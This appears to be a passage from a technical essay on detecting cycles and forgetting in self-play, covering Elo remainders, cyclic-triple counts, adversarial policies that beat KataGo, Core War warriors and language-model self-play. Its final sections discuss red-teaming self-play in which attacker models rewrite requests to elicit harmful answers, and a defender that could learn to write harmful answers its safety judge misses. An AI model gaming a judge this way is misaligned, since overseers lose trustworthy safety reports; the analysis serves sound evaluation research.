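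Ratings fitted by the usual method differ slightly from row averages. Balduzzi and colleagues show that a stable set of Elo ratings has to predict each player's total score correctly. In the ranked set, the fitted ratings are about ±1.25, compared with row averages of ±1.19.

Log-odds are hard to estimate when one side wins nearly every rally. A result of 200 to 0 has infinite log-odds, so the experimenter has to adjust it, for example by adding half a win to each side, which gives 6.0. Lopsided cells are also noisier, since the standard error of the log-odds is 0.14 at a true win rate of 50% and about 0.7 at 99%. A large remainder in a lopsided cell may therefore come from one or two rallies.

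### A remainder without a cycle

The ranked set has a remainder even though it is transitive. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two steps at 80% should add up to a win rate of 94%, but checkpoint 3 won only 90% against checkpoint 1, and this shortfall produces the remainder. Among three checkpoints, a circle of wins appears only if the remainder is larger than the difference in ratings in every match where the two favour opposite sides. In the ranked set, the only such match is 1 against 3, where the remainder is 0.19 and the difference in ratings is 2.39. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, similarly warn that a non-zero remainder makes intransitivity likely but does not prove it.

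*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that this situation is common, and that real games are transitive without being additive. The players have a clear order, but differences in strength do not add up as the model requires. Badminton checkpoints could behave this way if even the best one sometimes missed an easy shot, because its win rate would then level off as opponents got weaker.

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) rejected the Bradley–Terry model for all eight sets of results they examined, including chess, Go, tennis and StarCraft. For seven of them, they tested whether the two players' ratings carried information beyond the difference between the ratings. A game with a perfect ranking could fail that test, so the rejections are not evidence of cycles.

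They also compared how well different models predicted the next result. With few games per player, Elo usually predicted better than models that allow cycles, because those models had too many quantities to estimate. Two of their data sets were nearly as dense as Ding's matrix, with an average of about 180 games per possible pair. The models that allow cycles predicted better than Elo on one of these, the card game Hearthstone, and slightly worse on the other, Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two language models. About 200 games per pair can thus be enough for a model with cycles to be useful, but only if the cycles among the competitors are sizeable.

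The same approach works for checkpoints. An experimenter can compute the ratings and the remainder from half of the rallies, then test whether adding the remainder improves predictions of the other half. If the remainder is just noise, adding it will make the predictions worse.

### Comparing the remainder with chance

Most of the noise ends up in the remainder rather than the ratings. The results of n checkpoints contain n(n − 1)/2 independent numbers. The ratings use n − 1 of them, which leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 for the remainder. With 30 checkpoints, that is 29 for the ratings and 406 for the remainder, so if all the checkpoints were equally strong, chance alone would produce a matrix that looked about 93% cyclic. The cyclic share is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of the noise.

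*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) gives a simple test for one set of three, which divides the sum of the three differences around the triangle by its standard error. With log-odds from 200 rallies per pair, the sum for the ranked set is 0.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This is 1.7 standard errors from zero and not significant at the 5% level. An 80% chance of detecting a sum of that size would require about 560 rallies per pair. For the circular set, the sum is 4.16, about 14 standard errors from zero.

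Singh and Davidov test the whole matrix at once. They square the gap between each observed result and the one the ratings predict, weight each square by the number of games, and add up the weighted squares. They then compare the total with the distribution it would have if the ratings explained everything except noise.

Their main tests assume numerical scores, such as a margin of points. They also outline a version for wins and losses based on the Bradley–Terry model, but do not consider it fully satisfactory. For checkpoints, simulation is a practical alternative. We can generate many matrices from the fitted ratings, with 200 rallies per cell, and count how often the simulated remainder is at least as large as the real one.

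A significant total does not identify a stable pattern. Singh and Davidov applied their test to nine seasons of American professional basketball and found that ratings failed to explain the results in any of them. But the set of teams they classed as cyclic changed considerably between seasons. A team classed as cyclic in one season had about a 51% chance of being classed as cyclic in the next, compared with 39% for other teams. Basketball teams change between seasons, so this turnover could be real. Frozen checkpoints stay the same, so an experimenter can replay a suspected cycle with fresh rallies as often as necessary.

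### Counting cyclic triples

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced a simpler statistic in 1940. It ignores the margin of each result and counts the triples in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The count does not require checking every triple. If sᵢ is the number of checkpoints that i beats, and there are no draws, then

number of cyclic triples = C(n, 3) − Σ C(sᵢ, 2),

where C(n, 3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the number of triples and C(s, 2) = s(s − 1)/2. The formula works because every triple that is not cyclic has exactly one member that beats the other two. A checkpoint with sᵢ wins plays that part in C(sᵢ, 2) triples, one for each pair of opponents it beats. *Extension of Hyperspace Selections* (2023) also gives the largest possible count, which is (n³ − n)/24 for odd n and (n³ − 4n)/24 for even n.

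In the six-checkpoint example of forgetting, checkpoints 1 to 6 have 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 3 wins. The sum of C(sᵢ, 2) is 14, so six of the 20 triples are cyclic. Each cyclic triple consists of checkpoint 6, one checkpoint it beats (3, 4 or 5), and one it can no longer beat (1 or 2).

For 30 checkpoints the maximum is 1,120 of 4,060 triples, and chance alone can come close to it. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, consider players with a fixed ranking in which the better player wins each match with probability p. The expected number of cyclic triples is then

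C(n, 3) × p(1 − p).

In a checkpoint matrix, the "match" is the majority of 200 rallies. Suppose each checkpoint is truly better than all earlier ones, by the same margin each time:

| True win rate against every earlier checkpoint | Chance of winning the majority of 200 rallies | Expected number of cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (all equal) | 50% | 1,015 |
| 52% | 71% | about 830 |
| 55% | 92% | about 290 |
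| 60% | 99.8% | about 8 |

None of these cases contains a real cycle. Slow, steady improvement could explain a report of 300 cyclic triples among 30 checkpoints, even though that count would look like strong evidence of intransitivity.

Counting cyclic triples can also miss real cycles. In one simulation, Singh and Davidov built a cyclic pattern into two overlapping triples among 30 items, with ten comparisons per pair. At the 5% level, the count detected the pattern in only 7.8% of trials, barely above its false-alarm rate, while the test based on squared gaps detected it in 81.8%. If the other items are evenly matched, chance produces about 1,015 cyclic triples with a standard deviation of 28, so a few more don't stand out. The count also ignores the size of each win rate, treating 51% the same as 99%.

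The count is more useful if it leaves out doubtful results, for example by including only triples in which all three wins are significant. The next step is to find which checkpoints the cycles involve. Sanjaya and colleagues did this for chess by making a matrix with 1 for each win and 0 otherwise, then cubing it. Each diagonal entry of the result is the number of cyclic triples that include that player. In the forgetting example, checkpoint 6 is in all six cyclic triples, and no other checkpoint is in more than three.

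### Why neither statistic shows that training went round a cycle

The size of the remainder and the number of cyclic triples can't show by themselves that a learner cycled, because cycling depends on the order in which the checkpoints appeared and neither calculation uses it. Renumbering the 30 checkpoints at random would leave both results unchanged. A learner that moved from rock to paper to scissors and then stopped would produce a cyclic triple without ever returning to an earlier strategy.

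Balduzzi and colleagues describe three Go programs whose results were intransitive, although the programs were not successive stages of a single learner. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Their Elo ratings, calculated from a larger set of eight programs, predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

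The six-checkpoint examples show how far the statistics can differ from what happened in training. Suppose now that each winner wins 80% of the time:

| Run | Cyclic triples (maximum 8) | Remainder's share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 0 | 22% |
| Forgetting | 6 | 76% |
| Cycling | 8 | 100% |

The forgetting run scores highly on both measures, although the learner never went round the circle. The steady-improvement run has a sizeable remainder because ratings predict that each checkpoint will beat older opponents by a larger margin, but its margin over its oldest opponents is no larger than its margin over its newest.

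To bring time back in, one can average the remainder over all pairs with the same difference in age. The values below are for the later checkpoint of each pair:

| Difference in age | Steady improvement | Forgetting | Cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 checkpoint | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.92 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.46 | −0.92 | 1.39 |
| 5 | −0.92 | −2.31 | −1.39 |

As the age difference grows, the remainder only falls in the first two runs, but in the cycling run it repeatedly falls and rises. A similar rise in the badminton matrix would be evidence that the network returned to earlier strategies, especially if it appeared at about the same age difference in all five seeds. The order in which strategies return also matters, because drift can bring old strategies back too. Ding reports neither a remainder nor a count of cyclic triples, and the published matrix covers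 only one run, so he is right to call the intransitivity "possible".

Extra copies of one strategy distort the ratings, as they do ordinary averages. In rock-paper-scissors where the favored strategy wins 80% of the time, adding a second scissors player raises rock's rating by 0.35, or about 60 Elo points, and lowers paper's by the same amount. A network that cycles but stays longer with one strategy can therefore seem to gain and lose strength when it only changes style. This matters most during the plateau in the badminton runs, because a network that improves slowly may leave many similar checkpoints.

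A small remainder does not prove that the game has no cycles, either. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) prove in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that the split exists for every symmetric game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, whether it covers all possible agents or only a few. But they warn that results from a few agents cannot reveal the whole game. If a run has produced only rock and paper, paper looks strictly better, and the cycle appears only once an agent plays scissors.

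Training new opponents is one way to look for the missing strategies. *GARIP* (2026), a study of self-play methods, froze each trained network and measured how often a freshly trained opponent beat it. It judged whether plain self-play was cycling from the shape of the training curve rather than from a matrix of finished agents. In one board game, plain self-play did not appear to cycle and was also the hardest method to exploit, with new opponents winning only 25% of the time. A training curve shows the order of events, which the remainder and the triple count leave out. But forgetting, as well as cycling, can make the curve rise and fall, so the experimenter still has to check whether the same strategies return.

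## Go programs: strong against past versions, beaten by a new kind of opponent

KataGo is an open-source Go program that far surpasses the best human players. Its developers rate its networks by playing them against each other, and by that measure KataGo has improved enormously. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat its strongest network in 97% of games but lost to amateurs. A tournament among KataGo's own checkpoints could not have revealed this weakness, because none of them could exploit it.

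*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that learns only by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a tree search uses this output to look ahead. The network then learns to predict the moves the search selects. More search makes the program stronger without further training. The usual measure of search is visits per move, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it plays.

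### Ratings from matches between networks

KataGo's public training run began in November 2020 on volunteers' computers. By one count on KataGo's website, 1,271 people had contributed 73.6 million training games and about 1.5 million rating games, which compare networks. About one game in 50 was therefore a rating game, whereas the matrices for repeated rock-paper-scissors took far more games than the training did.

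The rating games give each network an Elo rating, with random play at 0. Wu, posting as lightvector, explains in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* that even very old networks keep playing rating games. The project identifies the strongest network by subtracting two standard deviations from each rating and taking the highest result. A network at 13,250 with a standard deviation of 40 therefore ranks below one at 13,230 with a standard deviation of 10.

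During that discussion, the top-ranked network was rated about 13,227 after 3,292 games. A few days earlier, after about 2,000 games, its rating had been above 13,250. Luck probably explains part of the fall, since the highest of many noisy ratings tends to be too high. The whole scale can also shift when new games between early, weak networks change their estimated distance from random play.

Wu warns that rating differences are reliable only between networks of similar strength. A lead of 1,150 points means that the stronger network wins three games in four against opponents that win three in four against others, and so on through six steps. The Elo formula converts that lead to 750 wins for each loss, but nobody need have seen such a result between the two networks. A rating 13,227 points above random play corresponds to about 69 such steps, and the formula implies odds of about 10³³ to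 1.

The ratings are good evidence that later networks beat earlier ones. A full cross-play matrix would add direct matches between distant networks and might reveal forgetting that doesn't show up in the ratings. But it would still include only KataGo networks. If all of them misjudge a certain kind of position and none steers the game towards it, the matrix looks the same as if they all judged it correctly, and saving checkpoints more often would not change that.

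### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's strongest network and trained a new network, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires running that network but not seeing its weights. A random player would lose every game against the strongest network and learn slowly, so the adversary first faced early checkpoints, then later ones, and finally the strongest network with increasing amounts of search.

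Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

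They repeated the attack on the patched program and obtained a second adversary, which used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. It also beat the unpatched version:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits already make KataGo much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home computers. The attack's win rate at ten million visits is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 84% from 50 games, but search on this scale clearly did not remove the weakness.

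Amateurs, including novices on a public Go server, nevertheless beat the adversary. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no set of ratings can predict all three results. Based on the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, we would expect few such cycles around a program this strong. If these were the only three players, their method would put all of them in the top group.

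The adversary's results against older checkpoints also contradict the ratings. It did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier and weaker one. An adversary trained against that early network did poorly against later networks. Wang and colleagues infer that different checkpoints have different weaknesses. A network can therefore gain thousands of rating points and still become easier for a particular opponent to beat.

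### Groups that form a loop

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The second adversary lets KataGo form a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Wu's explanation, posted under the name lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, is that the network has learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe. Put simply, the network follows the group in every direction and adds up the empty points and other features that protect it. A ring has no end, so the network counts the same features several times and overestimates the group's safety. Wu believes that such a shortcut works in more than 99.9% of natural positions, so there is little pressure to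 learn a more complicated method.

He had found similar errors in other Go programs a couple of years earlier by testing positions directly. That method doesn't require an opponent that can exploit the error, but someone has to think of the right positions to test.

### Exploitability and two lower bounds

Exploitability measures how badly an agent does against the best possible opponent. Let w(σ, π) be the share of games that opponent σ wins against agent π. If the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is one half, and the agent's exploitability is

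E(π) = max w(σ, π) − 1/2, over all possible opponents σ.

It is 0 if no opponent can expect to win more than half the games, and 1/2 if some opponent always wins.

A checkpoint tournament takes the same maximum over the set S of saved checkpoints:

L(π) = max w(σ, π) − 1/2, over the checkpoints σ in S.

Every checkpoint is also a possible opponent, so L(π) is a lower bound on E(π). If the agent's lowest win rate against any checkpoint is m, then L(π) = 1/2 − m. Saving more checkpoints can raise L(π) but never reduce it.

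Suppose a run produces one checkpoint that always plays paper and a final one that always plays scissors. The final checkpoint wins every game against the first and draws with itself, so the bound on its exploitability is 0. Its true exploitability is 1/2, because an opponent that always played rock would beat it every time.

The bound is least informative for the last checkpoint, which is the agent that matters most. A checkpoint 400 Elo points behind a later one wins about 9% of games against it, so its exploitability is at least 1/2 − 0.09 = 0.41. In a steadily improving run, no other checkpoint beats the last one. A lowest win rate of 71%, like that of AlphaStar's best short runs, gives a bound of 1/2 − 0.71 = −0.21, which adds nothing because exploitability is never negative.

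Training an adversary gives a better lower bound on exploitability. The adversary's win rate of 0.973 against KataGo with 4,096 visits means that KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.973 − 0.5 = 0.473, apart from sampling error. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) developed a similar method in *Approximate Exploitability* because an exact calculation requires searching the whole game tree, which is impossible for a game as large as Go. In small games, where exploitability can be calculated exactly, their estimates converged to the true value.

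Large games offer no such guarantee, because a better adversary may exist. The first adversary's 1,000 losses to the patched KataGo gave a bound of 0. The second won all 1,048 games against the same program playing without search, which raised the bound to its maximum of 1/2. An attack may fail because the search for weaknesses was poor, as may have happened in Nolfi and Floreano's robot experiments.

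An agent can be highly exploitable without having a blind spot, since a perfect Go player might beat KataGo almost every time just by playing better. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked at how much computation the adversary used and whether it lost to ordinary players. The adversary's losses to amateurs show that it exploits a specific weakness.

### Attempted repairs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each. The first was already part of KataGo's public training run. Since December 2022, a small share of its self-play games have started from hand-picked positions with circular groups, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original attack. A May 2023 network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary, according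 to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They thought the old design might cause the weakness. New adversaries beat all three:

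| Defence | New adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 network | Circular groups | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 network | Circular groups | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary of the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
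| Vision transformer | Circular groups | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position.

The nine-round experiment produced a cross-play matrix of KataGo versions against adversaries. With at least 16 visits, each version of KataGo usually beat all earlier adversaries, and each adversary usually beat all earlier versions of KataGo. These results looked like the arms race that Nolfi and Floreano had hoped to see in their robots.

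Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the final version of KataGo, starting from an early checkpoint of the original attack and using none of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train its victim. The final KataGo had learned to beat the adversaries from the first eight rounds, but not circular attacks in general.

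The repair gave some protection, since the same adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that the defences generally increased the computation needed for an attack. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them once they were known.

The matrix also shows that a version can be exploitable even when an adversary trained to beat it does poorly. The adversaries of rounds 5, 6 and 8 did relatively poorly against the versions they trained to beat, but the ninth adversary could beat those versions even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

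The transformer result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a network training against an opponent that plays the same way has little incentive to explore unusual positions. They suggest trying policy-space response oracles or the method behind DeepNash, but did not test either. A league would help only if one of its members discovered circular attacks.

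In an interview given after these repairs, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because circular groups can combine with other features of a position in too many ways to cover by hand. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates do not measure the effect of later training.

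The variety of positions also limits how many flaws one adversary can reveal. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the repair study, a KataGo developer suggests that an adversary will probably find one or two of the many flaws, somewhat arbitrarily, and then exploit only those.

### Does the weakness matter in ordinary play?

One could reply that an opponent this strange is irrelevant, since large circular groups are rare and KataGo plays superbly without them. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before the attack, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses.

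The reply is right when the positions come from ordinary play. Someone who wants a sparring partner, help reviewing human games, or a way to tell which of two networks plays better can mostly rely on results against ordinary opponents. Suppose KataGo wins 99% of games against ordinary opponents and 3% against those that exploit the weakness. If one opponent in 1,000 exploits it, KataGo's overall win rate is still 98.9%.

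It fails when opponents can choose their strategy and gain by winning. Once the attack is known, more of them will use it, and if half do, the win rate in the example falls to 51%. They don't need to train an adversary to use it. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

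Keeping a network private only partly protects it. The adversary trained against KataGo also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either. These rates are low but surprising for a player that loses to amateurs. People have also used the adversary's method against several other programs.

The reply also does not defend the claim that KataGo has found a strategy nobody can reliably beat, or that its evaluation proves a position is won. One counterexample refutes either claim, however rarely it occurs in practice.

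All these attacks rely on KataGo staying the same while its opponent learns. An agent that kept learning from its losses might stop an opponent from winning the same way repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues proposed defences of this kind but did not test them. A tournament among frozen checkpoints cannot measure how quickly an agent would adapt.

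## Language models: programs and players evolved against their own past

Language models can take part in competitive training in two ways. A model can stay unchanged and write programs that fight each other, or it can be the player that learns. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) took the first approach. They counted cycles among the programs from each run and also tested the programs against human-written ones.

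### Core War

The programs competed in Core War, a game from 1984. Players write short programs, known as warriors, that run in the same circular memory of 8,000 cells. The machine executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code with an instruction that stops any process that reaches it. Some warriors scatter these instructions through the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for the opponent before attacking.

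The scoring rewards both survival and victory. A battle of N warriors has N points, spread evenly over its duration, and the warriors still running at each moment share the points for that moment. If one warrior in a duel crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. A warrior defeats another if it has the higher average score over 20 simulated duels with random starting positions.

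Each run starts with one warrior and adds a champion in every round:

1. Collect the champions of earlier rounds as starting material.
2. Pick a stored warrior and ask the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to improve it.
3. Test the result in a battle against the last K champions, all at once.
4. Store it if it scores higher than the stored warrior of the same type. The type depends on how many processes a warrior starts and how much memory it uses, so the search keeps a variety of warriors.
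5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then make the best warrior the new champion.

With K = 1, the search tests candidates against only the latest champion, as in latest-only self-play. A larger K resembles a hall of fame, except that the past champions also fight one another.

### Fewer cycles with a longer history

Kumar and colleagues carried out 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior, and counted cyclic triples among the champions. The total across all runs was 77% lower with K = 10 than with K = 1. They call K = 10 the full version, but it may have left out some ancestors. They average over 1,920 archives of stored warriors from the 96 full runs, which implies 20 rounds per run. If so, warriors in the later rounds faced only the last ten champions.

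A drop of this size is good evidence that a longer history made the champions' results more orderly, but the setup probably made cycling unusually easy with K = 1. Every round began with all the earlier champions available, so an old champion that beat the latest one could return without the language model having to rediscover it.

Some of the cycles may also be due to chance, because any difference in average score counts as a defeat and 20 simulations are few for evenly matched warriors. Ties could instead lower the number of cycles. Two warriors that both survive every simulation get exactly one point each, and a tie can't be part of a cycle. If a longer history produced warriors that were harder to kill, more ties could have lowered the count without making the ranking any clearer. Replaying the battles and counting only the cycles that reappear would address chance, and reporting the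 number of ties would show whether they became more common with longer histories.

Counting the triples requires a result for every pair of champions, so Kumar and colleagues must have had the full matrices, but they published only the percentage and a drawing of the cycles in one run. Neither shows whether the champions returned to old strategies in a regular order.

### Tests against human-written programs

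In a simpler experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 96% of the human-written warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie. But the average evolved warrior could defeat or tie only 28% of them, so most were specialists.

Champions from the runs with many rounds were also matched against 317 human-written warriors. On average, the share of these warriors that a champion defeated or tied rose from round to round. One of the strongest champions defeated 80% and tied another 4%. Each run had trained against at most one human warrior, the one it started from, so these results are much better evidence of general improvement than results against the run's own champions.

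The human-written warriors come from public collections, so some of them may be in the language model's training data. That probably explains little of the improvement, because warriors the model generated without evolution defeated only 1.7% of the human-written ones on average.

Performance against human warriors improved at every history length, including K = 1, which produced the most cycles. A run can therefore contain many cycles and still produce better programs. Training against only the latest champion can improve general skills, such as staying alive, even while the champions continue to beat one another in cycles.

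### Did the warriors converge?

Kumar and colleagues also report that, over successive rounds, warriors from different runs became more alike in behaviour but not in code. They describe a warrior's behaviour by its scores against the 317 human warriors, which form one row of a cross-play matrix. Within each run, these scores also changed less between rounds as the run went on. This slowdown is partly built into the method, because adding one more champion matters less when there are already many.

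The convergence across runs is more surprising, but it was weak. It appeared only in statistics over many runs, and complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds according to the fitted curve.

Some of the convergence could follow from improvement alone. If warriors in every run come to beat most human warriors, their rows will become similar whatever tactics they use. One could test this by comparing early and late warriors that beat the same number of human warriors. If the late ones still have more similar rows, improvement alone cannot explain the convergence.

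Kumar and colleagues used a language model to turn each warrior's code into a list of numbers, then compared the lists. But as with Alexandrov and colleagues' trading rules, differences in text do not prove that the warriors used different methods.

### Training the language model itself

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a negotiation game. The same model played both sides, and the prompt specified which side it was on. They aimed to improve reasoning outside the games, and one model's average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

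To compare self-play with training against a fixed opponent, they reported two win rates at three points in training:

| Training step | Model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite: wins against Gemini | Self-play model: wins against itself 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues take the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the model was exploiting a static opponent, and the steady win rates in self-play as a sign that the model was still being challenged. The table alone supports neither conclusion. Real improvement would also raise the win rate against Gemini, and a self-play model that had stopped changing would win about half its games against recent versions of itself.

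The three win rates in the self-play column correspond to cells close to the diagonal of a cross-play matrix, and very different runs could produce them. If the model gained steadily at the table's average rate, a 51.6% win rate for every 16 steps, and strength added up as Elo ratings assume, the model at step 384 would beat the starting model in about 83% of games. If it had cycled, it could win half of those games or fewer. The small leads are also hard to measure, since distinguishing 52.3% from 50% takes about 1,800 games.

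Self-play did improve the model's overall performance against a separate opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its win rate rose from 17.5% to 54.3% at tic-tac-toe, from 21.5% to 53.9% at poker and from 15.6% to 33.2% at negotiation. However, a player that chose random moves did better than the untrained model at tic-tac-toe and poker, so part of the gain may have come from basic competence, such as making legal moves, rather than from strategy.

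The tests compare the start and end of training, so the model could have forgotten or cycled in between. Liu and colleagues did not publish a matrix of checkpoints, but they did play three finished models against each other, each trained on a different game. Their results at Pig, a dice game that none had trained on, show how little a fixed opponent can reveal:

| Model's training game | Wins against Gemini 2.0 Flash | Wins against the other two models |
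|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 97.6% | 56.7% |
| Poker | 98.8% | 91.7% |
| Negotiation | 98.6% | 1.1% |

All three models beat Gemini almost every time, but one of them lost nearly every game to the other two. Two checkpoints can have the same win rate against an opponent this weak and still differ greatly in strength.

### Attackers and defenders

Self-play can also train a model to resist attempts to make it produce harmful answers. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Self-RedTeam. One model plays both an attacker, which rewrites a request, and a defender, which answers it. A second model judges whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Some requests are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

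The training curves measure each role against its current partner. The defender improved until nearly all its answers were harmless, while the attacker's success fell. Either a stronger defender or a weaker attacker would produce these curves.

The defenders were much less successful against outside prompts. On one collection of adversarial requests, the five models gave harmful answers to between 68% and 99% of requests before training and between 21% and 54% after. This was a clear improvement, but the defenders' near-perfect record against their own attackers greatly overstated how safe they were.

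The paper also proves that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe answer to every request. If some request produced an unsafe answer, an attacker could send it every time, and the defender would do better by always refusing. But at an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing strategy. The proof depends on the judge's definition of "safe", and it does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. Success against the current attacker doesn't show that the defender has reached one, because a different attacker might still find an unsafe answer.

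Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on fixed sets of requests and against three existing attack methods. They did not publish a matrix of old and new attackers and defenders, so their results do not show whether the final defender could still resist attacks from the middle of training.

They did classify the attackers' tactics near the end of training. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic made up more than 30%. Repeating this classification throughout training would show whether attackers returned to old tactics in a similar order.

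*R-Diverse* (2026) describes cycling in a related method, in which one model writes problems and another solves them. If the training rewards variety only within the current batch, the problem-writing model can go back to earlier types of problem in later rounds, which the paper calls "cross-iteration mode cycling". Detecting it requires comparing new problems with those from earlier rounds.

*GPT-Red* (2026) comes closer to a full checkpoint tournament. It reports how attacker checkpoints performed against earlier and later defender checkpoints on a task that tests which instructions a model follows when they conflict. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender. Since the comparison holds each defender fixed, this is good evidence that the attackers neither cycled nor forgot much on this task.

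Comparing each attacker's success against successive defenders would show whether the defenders improved too. Even if the matrix showed steady improvement, a new kind of attack could still succeed. The matrix from KataGo's nine rounds of repairs also looked like steady progress, yet a separately trained adversary beat the final version.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) instead uses the original model as a fixed opponent, testing trained attackers against it as defender and trained defenders against it as attacker. This makes scores from different stages of training comparable, but these tests do not match trained attackers against trained defenders. The study also separates attacks that failed on their own from attacks that the defender stopped. A table of success rates alone would combine the two, so a defender could look strong only because the attacker was weak.

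### When the judge makes mistakes

The rules determine the result in Core War and tic-tac-toe, but another model judges the contests between attackers and defenders, so that model's mistakes affect every cell of their cross-play matrix.

Let t be the true share of attacks that produce a harmful answer. Suppose the judge wrongly labels a share a of the harmless answers as harmful, and misses a share b of the harmful ones. The share it reports is

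o = a + (1 − a − b)t.

With a = 5% and b = 10%, a defender that never gives a harmful answer still appears to do so 5% of the time. Running more contests does not average these errors out. If a and b are the same in every cell, the matrix still ranks the checkpoints correctly, but the differences between them look smaller than they are.

The greater danger is that the error rates change during training. The defender earns a reward whenever the judge calls its answer harmless, so it can gain by learning to write harmful answers that the judge misses. The table shows the reported rates for an early and a late defender if the judge's share of missed answers grows from 10% to 50%:

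| True share of harmful answers | Reported for the early defender | Reported for the late defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 27.5% |

A defender whose true rate stayed at 20% would seem to have improved by eight points. The error would affect all the late defender's results, so it would look like a real pattern in the matrix rather than noise.

Liu and colleagues checked for this problem by training one model with a different judge. On one set of adversarial requests, the original model gave harmful answers 30.3% of the time. The rate fell to 17.9% after training with the usual judge and to 15.6% after training with the different one. If the model trained with the usual judge had mainly learned that judge's mistakes, the model trained with the different judge should have done worse when the usual judge scored it. It did better, which is good evidence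 against that explanation, although the two judges may share some mistakes.

They also argue that four of their test sets avoid the problem because the requests have predefined labels. This argument is weaker, because a label can establish that a request is harmful but not whether the model refused it. Their evaluation uses a classifier to decide that.

The experimenter could have people check a sample of answers to estimate a and b, then recover the true rate as t = (o − a) / (1 − a − b). The sample should include answers from both early and late checkpoints, since a correction based only on early ones would not account for the change in the table.

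### Two roles in one model

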